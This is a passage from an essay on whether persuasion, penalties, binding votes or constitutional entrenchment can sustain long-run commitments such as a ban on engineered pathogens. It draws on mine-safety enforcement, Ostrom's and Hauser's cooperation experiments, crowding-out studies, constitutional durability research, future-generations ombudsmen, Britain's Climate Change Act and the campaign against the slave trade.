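The pyramid works best when the regulator and the company will meet again, when the regulator can see breaches, and when society can survive the first breach. Engineered pathogens may not meet any of these conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the first condition isn't met for customs offenders whom an official will never see again. Persuasion won't work on those who care only about profit, but Ayres and Braithwaite think the state has the resources to punish automatically only the most serious offences.

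Coal mining shows how much regulation normally depends on surviving mistakes and learning from them. According to research at BYU, a fatal accident in an American coal mine makes another about 85 percent less likely, but the effect fades away within five years. An industry cannot learn this way from an accident that kills billions.

Defenders of the pyramid can reply that disasters seldom come without warning. Quinlan's review of 23 fatal mine incidents in five countries, which he describes in Hazards, found that failure to heed warning signs was one of ten recurring causes. A regulator could therefore escalate over lesser breaches, such as missing samples. Suppose four lesser breaches come before a release, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. But if they respond to the first breach they notice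 with advice and the second with a warning, and act only on the third, the chance that they act in time falls to 31 percent.

Escalating slowly therefore makes the pyramid fair but is a weakness when the final breach is catastrophic. A government could respond by starting higher up. It might suspend a laboratory's licence the first time it refuses an inspection, and keep friendly advice for harmless paperwork errors. Braithwaite leaves room for this, because he describes beginning at the bottom as a presumption. But a government that starts higher up will sometimes punish honest scientists for misunderstandings, and lose some of the goodwill that the approach was supposed to protect.

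Officials must also be willing to act on warnings. After several American mine disasters in 2006, Congress allowed fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. The Pump Handle, a public-health blog, reports that the Mine Safety and Health Administration used this power more than 125 times at coal mines in five years. It never used it at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, although it cited the mine dozens of times in one year for breaking its ventilation plan. An explosion there killed 29 miners in April 2010.

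The agency had another power, to impose stricter treatment on mines with a pattern of violations. But it had to send a warning first, and it counted only violations that were no longer under appeal, so a company could delay the stricter treatment by contesting its citations. In 2013 the agency dropped both requirements. *A Victory for American Coal Miners* (Goodwin, 2013) reports the agency's estimate that the change would prevent nearly 1,800 non-fatal injuries over ten years. That figure was a forecast, but the reform itself strengthened the agency's enforcement pyramid by removing the warning level.

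New Zealand had a similar failure in November 2010, when an explosion killed 29 men at the Pike River coal mine. The official inquiry found that workers had reported explosive concentrations of methane 21 times in the 48 days before the explosion. The government had only two inspectors for the country's mines, and they had assumed that the company was complying with the law. The regulation scholar Neil Gunningham warned in the NZ Herald that even the best law of this kind may fail if officials implement it badly or the industry successfully resists it.

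Better staffing and firmer rules might have prevented both explosions. They would help less against a scientist who keeps perfect records while secretly making a pathogen, since the first breach anyone sees may be its release. They would help least against a government, because a state weapons programme has no licence to revoke and the inspectors who might notice its warning signs work for the government running it.

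## What experiments show about promises, binding votes and penalties

A government's own inspectors can hardly stop it from running a secret weapons programme, so other countries have to rely partly on its promises. History provides weak evidence on whether promises hold without force, because governments choose which promises to make and many other things change at the same time. In a laboratory, researchers can give many groups the same temptation, let some talk, punish one another or vote, and compare the results. Experiments inside and outside the laboratory have also tested whether penalties weaken goodwill.

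### Promises with and without fines

Hobbes thought covenants were only words without a sword to back them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared groups whose members could only make promises, only fine one another, or do both. Each group had eight players, who played for money over many rounds. In every round, each player divided some tokens between a private investment, which paid a fixed amount per token, and a shared one, which worked like a fishery, paying well when few tokens went in and worse for everyone as more did.

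Ostrom and colleagues measured a group's success by how much more it earned from the shared investment than the same tokens would have earned privately. In their game this was proportional to X × (72 − X), where X is the total number of tokens the group put into the shared investment. It is highest at 36 tokens and zero at 72. At 36, any one player could still gain by adding more, because most of the loss would fall on the others. Selfish players would end up putting in a total of 64, where the group's success is (64 × 8) / (36 × 36), or about 40 percent of the maximum.

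*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that players who could neither talk nor fine anyone earned 37 percent of the maximum when each had 10 tokens per round, close to the prediction for selfish players. Players with 25 tokens each could do more damage and earned −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better to leave the shared investment alone.

Other groups played ten rounds like this and then met face to face before every later round. They still decided in private, and nobody could enforce what they had agreed. The groups with 10 tokens each earned nearly 100 percent of the maximum, and their members broke the agreement in only 19 of 368 decisions, although standard game theory predicts that talking would change nothing under these conditions. The groups with 25 tokens each faced a greater temptation. They earned 62 percent of the maximum, and their members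 broke the agreement 13 percent of the time.

Ostrom and colleagues tested fines only with 25 tokens. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The last column of the table subtracts the fines and the fees players paid to impose them.

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of the maximum earned | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
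| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Fine one another | 39% | No gain left |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone did much worse than talk alone. Adding fines to talk may have helped, but 69 percent is only a little more than 62, and the groups with both had talked just once instead of before every round. We therefore can't tell from this comparison exactly how much the fines added.

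The best results came from groups that designed their own fines. Ostrom and colleagues invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups chose fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. These groups earned 90 percent of the maximum possible after fines were deducted, according to Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). The two groups without fines earned 56 percent, and their members broke the agreement 42 percent of the time.

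That difference gives Hobbes's view some support, but four groups is a very small sample, and people who vote for fines may already be more committed to the agreement. In 2010 the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman published an experiment that addressed this second problem. Their players voted on whether to adopt a rule that made cheating unprofitable, but a computer sometimes overrode the vote and decided at random. The same rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it, even after the researchers allowed for differences between those who voted for and against it.

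Talking helped players in Ostrom's experiments find the best plan, and it also discouraged cheating. Players could see from the group's total that somebody had cheated, but not who it was. Ostrom reports that a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat stop. Since nobody knew who the cheat was, the rebuke couldn't hurt her reputation, so it probably worked on her conscience. This is evidence in favour of persuasion, but people who meet face to face may also start to feel loyal to one another, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

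Later experiments give less support to fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* compares talk and fines in another game about a shared resource. Talk was significantly more effective than fines, which increased neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also talk.

Ostrom also joined a team led by the social scientist Marco Janssen that wanted to study a more realistic resource. More than 400 students moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back unless the players harvested them too quickly. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), players who could message one another did much better, and continued to do better after the researchers stopped the messages. Being able to fine one another did not improve the harvest. Janssen writes in a blog post, *Science paper*, that his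 team doesn't know exactly why talking had such a strong and lasting effect.

So Hobbes was wrong about small groups whose members can talk and can see how much the group is taking. But one of Janssen's colleagues says the students' agreements broke down when one or two members ignored them.

### Punishment over ten rounds and over fifty

Fines may need more time to work than most experiments allow. The economists Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 with groups of three, whose members could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a common project. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50. Some groups of each length also let a player pay one token to take three from another member.

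Punishment increased giving in both the 10-round and the 50-round games. Groups with punishment earned less than groups without it over 10 rounds, because players spent so much on punishing one another. But they earned more over 50 rounds, because once free riders had learned that the others would punish them, the threat alone was usually enough.

This supports enforcement for goals that have to last, since the losses come early and the benefit continues. But the players could safely learn by trial and error. They saw what happened when some people free rode, and a few bad rounds did no permanent harm.

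Players also sometimes punish the wrong people. Ostrom noticed that a few players who had been fined took "blind revenge" on members who had behaved well, whom they suspected of imposing the fines. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported that such behaviour is far more common in some places than in others. They ran the same game with students in 16 cities, in groups of four. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens in each of 10 rounds, and group members could punish one another.

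In Boston, players seldom punished anyone who had given as much as they had or more, and the average contribution was 18 tokens. In Athens, many players punished people who had been more generous than they were, and the average contribution was less than 6. Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion and fare dodging.

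A group may therefore need a norm of cooperation before its members can safely punish one another. Rival governments may be in a worse position than the students in Athens, because each can describe its own retaliation as a response to cheating. An advocate of enforcement can fairly reply that Hobbes wanted a sovereign to punish people, not equals to fine one another. A court or an inspectorate can refuse to punish people who have kept the rule, and can stop those it punishes from taking revenge on whoever reported them. Most of the experiments on fines didn't include such a body, so they are weaker evidence against institutional enforcement than against letting everyone punish each other.

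### A pool that one generation can destroy

In all these games, the people who made the sacrifice also shared the benefit. But long-run goals often require sacrifices for people who can't repay them. In 2014, Oliver Hauser, David Rand and two colleagues published *Cooperating with the future*, which introduced a game with this feature, the Intergenerational Goods Game.

Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, each worth money. Each person can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills and another five people inherit it. If they take more than 50, the pool is gone and all later generations get nothing. The game has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each generation, so it lasts five generations on average.

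A fair share is 10 units each. Someone who takes 10 gives up another 10 she could have had, and the people who benefit cannot reward her. Hauser and colleagues therefore count anyone who takes 10 or fewer as a cooperator.

In 20 games, people could take whatever they liked from a shared pool. Although 68 percent of the participants cooperated, only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool. Two still had one by the third generation, and none did by the fourth. In most groups, a minority took so much that the others' restraint did not preserve the pool.

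In another 20 games, each of the five people proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. If the proposals were 5, 10, 10, 20 and 20, for instance, everyone would receive 10. All 20 pools survived through every generation.

Hauser and colleagues also made the temptation stronger by lowering the amount a generation could safely take from the pool, first to 40 units and then to 30. Each reduction of 10 units lowered a pool's chance of surviving a generation by about 15 percentage points. Making a future generation less likely had a smaller effect. In all these versions, pools with a vote still did much better than pools without one in the original game.

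The vote counts as institutional enforcement because it was binding, but nobody paid a fine in any of these games. The vote worked by preventing people from taking more than the others, which suits a goal that a single breach can ruin.

### Why the vote worked

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If 68 percent of people cooperate and the groups are random, the chance that all five members of a group cooperate is

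0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. Without a vote, one person who takes 20 will ruin the pool unless somebody else takes less than a fair share. With a vote, the pool is safe if at least three of the five cooperate, and the chance of that is 81 percent.

But an 81 percent chance per generation isn't enough to explain the result, because a pool would then have only a 4 percent chance of lasting 15 generations (0.81¹⁵ ≈ 0.04). The vote also changed what people chose. Under it, 88 percent of participants proposed 10 or less. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured conditional cooperators that nobody else would take advantage of them. When 88 percent of people cooperate, the chance of a cooperative majority rises to 98.6 percent per generation, and a pool has about an 81 percent chance of lasting 15 generations. In the researchers' simulations, which drew at random from participants' actual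 decisions, 84 percent of pools lasted that long.

In another treatment, the vote bound only three of the five people, and the other two took what they liked. In the simulations, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations, but the pools didn't all collapse at once. A pool with a 76 percent chance of surviving each generation has less than a 2 percent chance of surviving 15. Hauser and colleagues compare this treatment to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which did not bind every country.

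The vote can only carry out what the majority wants. If 40 percent of people were cooperators, a group of five would have a cooperative majority only 32 percent of the time. Luck would matter much less in a country with millions of voters, where a cooperative majority would almost always save the pool and a selfish one would almost always destroy it. Even with binding votes, then, someone still has to persuade most people, though not everyone.

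Each generation also held its own vote and could not pass rules that bound later generations. A single selfish majority was enough to end the game. The experiment therefore doesn't test entrenchment, or whether people would obey a limit that an earlier generation had set.

More importantly, the participants could not disobey their own vote, because the software gave everyone the median amount, without error or expense. A real vote is binding only if someone can make the losers comply, and Hobbes would say that this is what his sword is for. The experiment gives us good reason to want binding decisions about the future, but it doesn't show how sovereign states could come to accept them.

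Hauser and colleagues also found that, across 128 countries, more democratic governments had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for wealth, corruption and several other factors. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure.

### When nobody knows the limit

People who protect a real resource seldom know exactly how much damage it can take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 people recruited online. A generation could now take only 40 units without destroying the pool. Half the groups knew this, and the others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50.

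Without a vote, 2 of 12 generations preserved the pool when they knew the limit, and 3 of 13 did so when they didn't. With a vote, 28 of 32 (87.5 percent) preserved it when they knew the limit, and 22 of 26 (85 percent) did so when they didn't. Voting therefore worked almost as well when people were unsure of the limit, but with so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

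Voting can help both by overruling extreme choices and by leading people to choose to take less. Balmford and colleagues also separated these effects by taking the amounts people had chosen without a vote and calculating what would have happened if each group had received its median. When people knew the limit, the median rule alone raised the simulated chance of preserving the pool from 19 to 33 percent, while real voting raised it to 90 percent, so most of the improvement came from people choosing to take less. When they didn't know the limit, the rule alone raised the chance from 8 to 56 percent and real voting raised it to 78 percent, so overruling extreme choices accounted for most of the improvement.

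In the replication, generations that voted preserved the pool much more often than those under the alternative, but one in eight still destroyed a pool it could have passed on. If each generation has an 87.5 percent chance of preserving the pool, the chance that it lasts 15 generations is only 0.875¹⁵, or about 13 percent.

The kind of vote may also matter. Balmford and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which electing representatives to make the decisions led to less cooperation. Few countries could let every citizen vote directly on how to regulate laboratories, so the success of direct voting in groups of five may not carry over to parliaments.

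### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can reduce compliance through crowding out if it lowers the value people place on the goal (v in the compliance condition) by more than the expected punishment it adds (pF).

The most famous example comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

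Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force. There was no similar increase at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini, who published the study in 2000, offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, and that they shouldn't take advantage of her. The fine turned her time into something they could buy. Alternatively, parents may have been just as considerate as before, but less afraid of being late. They may not have known how the centre would react if they were often late, and then inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

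These explanations have different implications for a long-run goal. A larger fine would solve the problem if parents had only become less afraid, but if the fine had changed how they thought about being late, it might have damaged their goodwill in a way that would be slow to repair. Lateness stayed high after the fine ended, which fits both explanations, and the study followed parents for only four weeks after that.

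A trivial payment may be worse than none, though a substantial one can more than make up for any goodwill it destroys. In another experiment from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini asked students to answer 50 quiz questions. Unpaid students got about 28 right. Those who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, and those who received a whole shekel got about 35.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles looked for crowding out on a national scale. In three surveys, they asked the same panel of Germans how willing they were to get vaccinated if it was voluntary, and how willing if the government required it. They reported in 2022 that about 3 percent of the panel opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while over 16 percent consistently opposed compulsory vaccination. People who distrusted public institutions were especially likely to object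 to compulsion.

A requirement would not necessarily have lowered the vaccination rate. Suppose these firm opponents were the only people who would refuse. Compulsion would raise their share of the population from 3.3 to 16.5 percent, but if penalties made more than 80 percent of them comply, fewer people would go unvaccinated than under a voluntary policy. But more citizens would be resentful, and they might refuse the next vaccine if it were voluntary.

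People's later behavior was more encouraging for governments than their earlier statements. In 2021 several European countries began to require proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated in 2022 that these certificates had raised vaccination by about 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. These results suggest that a government can use a good deal of pressure before resentment outweighs its effect, but they don't directly test Schmelz and Bowles's prediction because the certificates didn't make vaccination compulsory.

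Evidence from rural Colombia is also less clear than it first seems. Ostrom describes an experiment in which people from ten villages that depended on local natural resources played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting in a forest. After some practice rounds, the researchers let players in five villages talk to each other. In the other five, they announced a limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection in each round and a penalty for anyone found over the limit. Players with this rule harvested more than players who could talk.

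Ostrom cites this result alongside other research on regulations that crowd out voluntary cooperation. But the experiment compared a weak rule with talk, which we already know is very effective, so the rule may have done no damage. The rule was weak because, at those odds of being caught, a purely selfish player would obey only if the penalty was at least 16 times what she gained by breaking it. To detect crowding out, researchers would have to show that players harvested more under the rule than with neither talk nor a rule.

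Enforcement can also displace a community's own institutions, even if nobody's values change. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Ostrom, the rules that local people had made lost their legal standing, but governments didn't have the money or staff to monitor the resources themselves, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. A national authority that takes over from scientists who already police one another could make the same mistake if it abolishes their system before its own inspectors are ready.

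### When a law strengthens the norm

Sometimes a penalty leaves people more committed than before. In 2002 Ireland put a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and shoppers cut their use by about 90 percent. Very few Irish shoppers reasoned that 15 cents was a fair price for a bag, as a parent in Haifa could have reasoned that 10 shekels was a fair price for being late. The levy proved popular, and many people came to see carrying a plastic bag as antisocial.

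People may have responded differently because they had different ideas of what the charges were for. The Irish government ran a publicity campaign about litter before it introduced the levy, so shoppers could see the levy as a reminder of a duty to everyone. The day-care centres only announced their fine. This explanation is a plausible guess based on two cases. Another possible reason is that shoppers could easily avoid the levy by bringing their own bags, whereas a parent stuck at work couldn't avoid being late.

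Swiss voting fines are a cleaner example of a penalty that worked because of the message it sent. Several cantons used to fine people who didn't vote, but the fines were so small that they can hardly have frightened anyone. The economist Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished them. Apparently citizens had understood from the law that voting was a duty, and took the repeal to mean that it no longer was.

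In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld let players contribute to a common project. Some groups had a law that fined players who didn't contribute, but the fine was too small to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish person. The law had little effect when the researchers imposed it, but players contributed considerably more when they had voted for it themselves. The vote may have shown each player that the others intended to cooperate.

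On this evidence, a fine seems most likely to damage goodwill when it is small, comes without an explanation, and replaces a sense of obligation that was already working. A penalty seems more likely to strengthen a norm when people can see the reason for it and have had some say in it. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people see a law as a message as well as a threat. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that penalties destroy goodwill or that they strengthen it.

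A ban on engineered pathogens could meet these conditions fairly easily. Most biologists already disapprove of making them, so they would probably see the reason for a heavy penalty. Crowding out is a greater worry for routine tasks such as reporting accidents. A scientist who reports spills out of a sense of duty may stop if she has to pay a fine for each one.

### From small groups to states and companies

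Behaviour in the laboratory sometimes matches behaviour outside it. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a contribution game with people who fish on a lake in north-eastern Brazil, and also measured the holes in their nets. Larger holes let young fish escape and breed, which helps everyone on the lake. Ostrom reports that people who gave more in the game tended to use nets with larger holes. The game therefore reflected how they behaved when fishing, though the choice of net closely resembled the decision in the experiment.

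Decisions about dangerous technologies are less similar. Participants in the 2023 version of Hauser's game could earn a bonus of at most one dollar, whereas a government might believe that a weapon would save it from defeat. People who leave half a dollar for strangers might behave differently if their jobs or their country were at risk. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how many people would cooperate. If peer fines achieve little when everyone has only small sums to lose, it's reasonable to ask why they would work better between armed rivals, but the figure of 68 percent cooperators can't be used to estimate the share of trustworthy governments.

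Players in Ostrom's games also learned after every round exactly how much the group had put into the shared investment, so they always knew whether somebody had cheated. Governments have no such figure for secret research on pathogens, so two countries could talk as openly as Ostrom's players did and still fail to keep an agreement.

Companies also face competitive pressure that the players don't. Researchers choose who takes part in a game, and a generous player stays in it however little she earns. But a company that gives up a profitable but dangerous product may lose customers and investors to a competitor that doesn't. Over time, the market could contain a smaller share of cooperators than the population it draws on, and an industry vote like the one in Hauser's game might produce a majority for taking everything. A cooperative majority would be more likely if the vote included the wider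 public, who would share the danger but not the profit.

States and companies have some advantages over a group of strangers. They deal with one another for decades, employ people to study the problem, and can write more detailed agreements than eight students can in a few minutes. They can also create a separate body to punish breaches instead of leaving punishment to the other parties. Few of the games include such a body, so their results may well understate what a good institution can do.

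### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies shows what happens to goodwill when a penalty that protects later generations is removed. Researchers could find out by adding penalties to Hauser's game. Some chains of generations would play without any rule. In others, people could talk, would face a fine for taking more than 10 units, or would hold a binding vote. The computer would catch only some offenders, since real inspectors also miss some.

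Players in some chains would vote on whether to have fines, and the computer would ignore some votes at random, as in the experiment by Dal Bó and his colleagues. That would show whether fines work better when people choose them. After seven generations, the researchers would abolish the fines in half the chains that had them. If people in those chains then took more than people who had never faced a fine, the fines would have weakened their goodwill. The researchers would have to replace any pool that had run out, because otherwise they would compare only the most cooperative chains.

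The same experiment could test entrenchment. In some chains, the founding generation would set a limit that later generations could change only if four of the five members agreed. This would protect the pool from a bare majority of selfish people. Researchers could also start some chains with a limit that was too high and see whether later generations corrected it.

The experiment would have to be large. A rule that gives the pool a 99 percent chance of surviving each generation preserves it for 15 generations 86 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a rule that gives it a 97 percent chance. Researchers would need about 50 chains under each rule to detect that difference reliably. With five people in each generation, that could mean 3,750 people per rule. Even then, each generation would consist of strangers who had just read the instructions, rather than people who had grown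 up under the rule and learned its purpose from their parents.

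## How long public commitments to the future have lasted

Constitutions are the most familiar kind of entrenchment. Citizens grow up under their country's constitution and learn what it is for, so constitutions test commitments over longer periods than any laboratory can.

### Why most constitutions die young

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they found, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. If that rate of failure were constant, fewer than 3 in 100 would last a century.

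The main threat, in their theory, is a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Nobody outside the country enforces a constitution, and judges have no army, so other politicians and ordinary citizens have to resist. Anyone who resists alone will suffer for nothing, so entrenchment relies on people who will resist if they expect others to. A written rule helps because people know in advance what counts as a violation, and each can expect the others to object to the same act.

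Wars and regime changes make a constitution more likely to fail, but its design matters too. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, link three features to a long life. Inclusion means many groups help write and approve the text, specificity means it goes into detail, and flexibility means people can amend or reinterpret it fairly easily. Norway's constitution of 1814 had all three. Peasants held 37 of the 112 seats in the assembly that wrote it, and Norwegians have since amended it 316 times.

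The American constitution is the oldest still in force, and it is much harder to amend than the second oldest, so flexibility can't be essential to a constitution's survival. The features associated with long-lived constitutions may also be signs of something else that makes them last. Ginsburg and Melton point out that negotiators who can agree on a lot of detail probably trust each other already, and that this trust might keep a constitution in force whatever it says.

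More importantly for a long-run goal, a constitution can survive by giving up what its founders wanted. Amendments to Norway's constitution turned a monarchy in which the king governed into a parliamentary democracy, and in 1851 they let Jews enter the country. Few people would regret either change, but a ban on engineered pathogens could be removed in the same way while the rest of the constitution stayed in force. Rules can also outlast the constitution they were written in. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of new constitutions with those of the ones they replaced and found a correlation of 0.53, so a good deal of the old content carried over. The figure of 19 years is a reason for caution about entrenchment, but it doesn't measure how long any particular rule will last.

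### Which rights governments honour

A rule can also stay in a constitution while the government ignores it. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promise on six political rights with how governments behave. They later extended the work into a book. They report in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* that countries whose constitutions promise free speech, education or healthcare, or forbid torture, do no better on these things than countries whose constitutions don't. But the rights to form a trade union, form a political party and practise a religion are associated with better treatment.

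Chilton and Versteeg think the difference is that unions, parties and churches are already organised, with members, money and a strong reason to resist government restrictions. They can persuade people that the government has crossed a line, and assure potential protesters that others will join them. People whose free speech is under attack often have no such organisation behind them. Even organised groups usually only slow a determined government down, so Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps.

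Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a country where unions are already powerful is more likely to write union rights into its constitution. *Empirical constitutional studies*, a review of this research, lists isolating causes as one of the field's main difficulties but finds the book's results credible.

If Chilton and Versteeg are right, rules that protect future generations are at a serious disadvantage, because people who don't exist yet can't organize to defend them. Such rules need supporters who benefit from them now, or an official whose job is to defend them.

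### Officials who speak for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries, comment on bills, and ask for time to prepare his opinion. He had no veto, but a delay could kill a bill that had a deadline, such as a budget. His influence is hard to measure because he worked mainly by getting committees to reconsider bills before the final vote. When his five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the commission. Members had complained about its cost and how far it could interfere in their work.

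Hungary initially gave its ombudsman for future generations strong powers. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, go to court, and in some cases seek to suspend an official decision that threatened irreversible damage. His office investigated hundreds of complaints, including one about a straw-burning power plant planned for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. Under that constitution, which also requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, Hungary has had a single general ombudsman since 2012. A deputy for future generations can propose an investigation but can't open one alone.

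Wales created a commissioner for future generations through a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term, and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why in public, but the commissioner can't block its decision or fine it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister cited the motorway's cost as well as its effect on the environment, so Howe may have made little difference.

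The Welsh office has outlasted the two with stronger powers, but its weaker powers may not be the reason. Labour led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first decade, so during that time the office, unlike Hungary's, never faced a change of ruling party.

Purely advisory bodies are often short-lived as well. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2016) describes several units that prime ministers set up to think about the long term. Australia's lasted from 1973 until soon after a change of government at the end of 1975. Britain's, founded by Edward Heath in 1970, ended under Margaret Thatcher, who was from the same party. New Zealand's second attempt lasted barely a year, while a separate unit that helped the prime minister with day-to-day problems survived. Boston explains that the more advisers concentrate on distant problems, the less useful they are to the politicians who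 can close their offices.

### The Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government itself to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Only a handful of MPs voted against it. The original target was an 80 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 a Conservative government raised this to net zero, meaning that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits.

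A 2050 target is easy to leave to somebody else, so the Act divides it into five-year limits called carbon budgets. Beament explains in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the government must put each budget into law on a strict timetable. It does so about 12 years ahead, so ministers usually set limits for their successors. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject its advice but must explain why. They must also publish plans for meeting the budgets.

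If the plans are inadequate, anyone with enough interest in the matter can ask a court to review them. Environmental groups won such cases in 2022 and 2024, when the High Court found that the government had not properly shown how its policies would deliver the cuts. The judges made ministers write a better plan, but didn't fine anyone or order any power station to close.

Britain's emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, which ran to 2022. Not all of this was due to the Climate Change Act of 2008. Emissions were already falling before it passed, the financial crisis made the early budgets easier to meet, and European pollution rules and a carbon tax helped drive coal out of the power supply. In interviews published in 2021 by Alina Averchenkova and colleagues at the London School of Economics, people who had worked on British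 climate policy said the Act had made it steadier and better informed. They were well placed to judge, but many of them had helped make the policy.

The Climate Change Act binds ministers but not Parliament, which can repeal it by a simple majority. It survived the changes of ruling party in 2010 and 2024 because the main parties all supported it, but they no longer all do. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, also wants to abandon net zero.

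The House of Commons passed the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 by 332 votes to 94 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). It requires an 87 percent cut in emissions for 2038 to 2042. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it (Holder, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*, 2026). The Conservative energy spokeswoman, Claire Coutinho, had said that the target would make the country "weaker, poorer" (quoted in Associated Press, *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*, 2026). UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a repeal bill that Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose in September under a procedure that seldom produces a law.

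Prime Minister Andy Burnham recommitted Britain to net zero at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey. London Business News' *'A bunch of waffling delegates': Reform tears into Burnham's Cop climate crusade* also quotes him as saying that the consensus on climate action "has broken down". The government has begun to retreat from its target for 80 percent of new cars to be electric by 2030, according to Chartist's *Greenwatch*, an opinion column that supports stronger climate policy. So a country can keep its legal target while weakening the policies meant to meet it.

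If parliaments run for about five years, Britain will hold five more general elections before 2050. Suppose each has a 15 percent chance of producing a majority for repeal. The Act would then have about a 44 percent chance (0.85⁵) of surviving all five. Its supporters can lower the risk at each election by persuading voters, or by creating groups that would lose from repeal. Beament cites an estimate from the economics consultancy of the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' organisation, that Britain's net zero economy supports 1.1 million workers. On Chilton and Versteeg's theory, those workers and their employers may protect the Act better than its legal wording does. But they will care more about their own industries than about emissions in 2050.

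### Sixty years against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade lasted much longer, and it used persuasion, law and force in turn. In 1787, when British ships were carrying tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year, a small committee in London, mostly Quakers, began to organise against the trade. Its supporters gave lectures, published accounts of conditions on the ships, and stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with nearly 400,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and war with France then made reform look dangerous. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, 20 years after the campaign began.

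Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade was at first enforced with fines and the loss of the ship. Persuasion had produced the law, but it had not convinced the traders with the most to gain from breaking it. Some continued, often under foreign flags, and the politician Henry Brougham argued that their profits made the fines bearable. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a crime punishable by transportation to a penal colony, and open British involvement largely ended.

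Foreign slave traders were harder to stop. Britain sent warships to the African coast from 1808 and pressed other governments to sign treaties against the trade. It paid Spain £400,000 in 1817 for a promise to end it, but ships kept taking captives to Spanish Cuba for another 50 years. The historian David Eltis estimated that patrols captured roughly one slave ship in five. A trader facing those odds would still profit on average if a successful voyage earned him more than a quarter of what he lost on a captured one.

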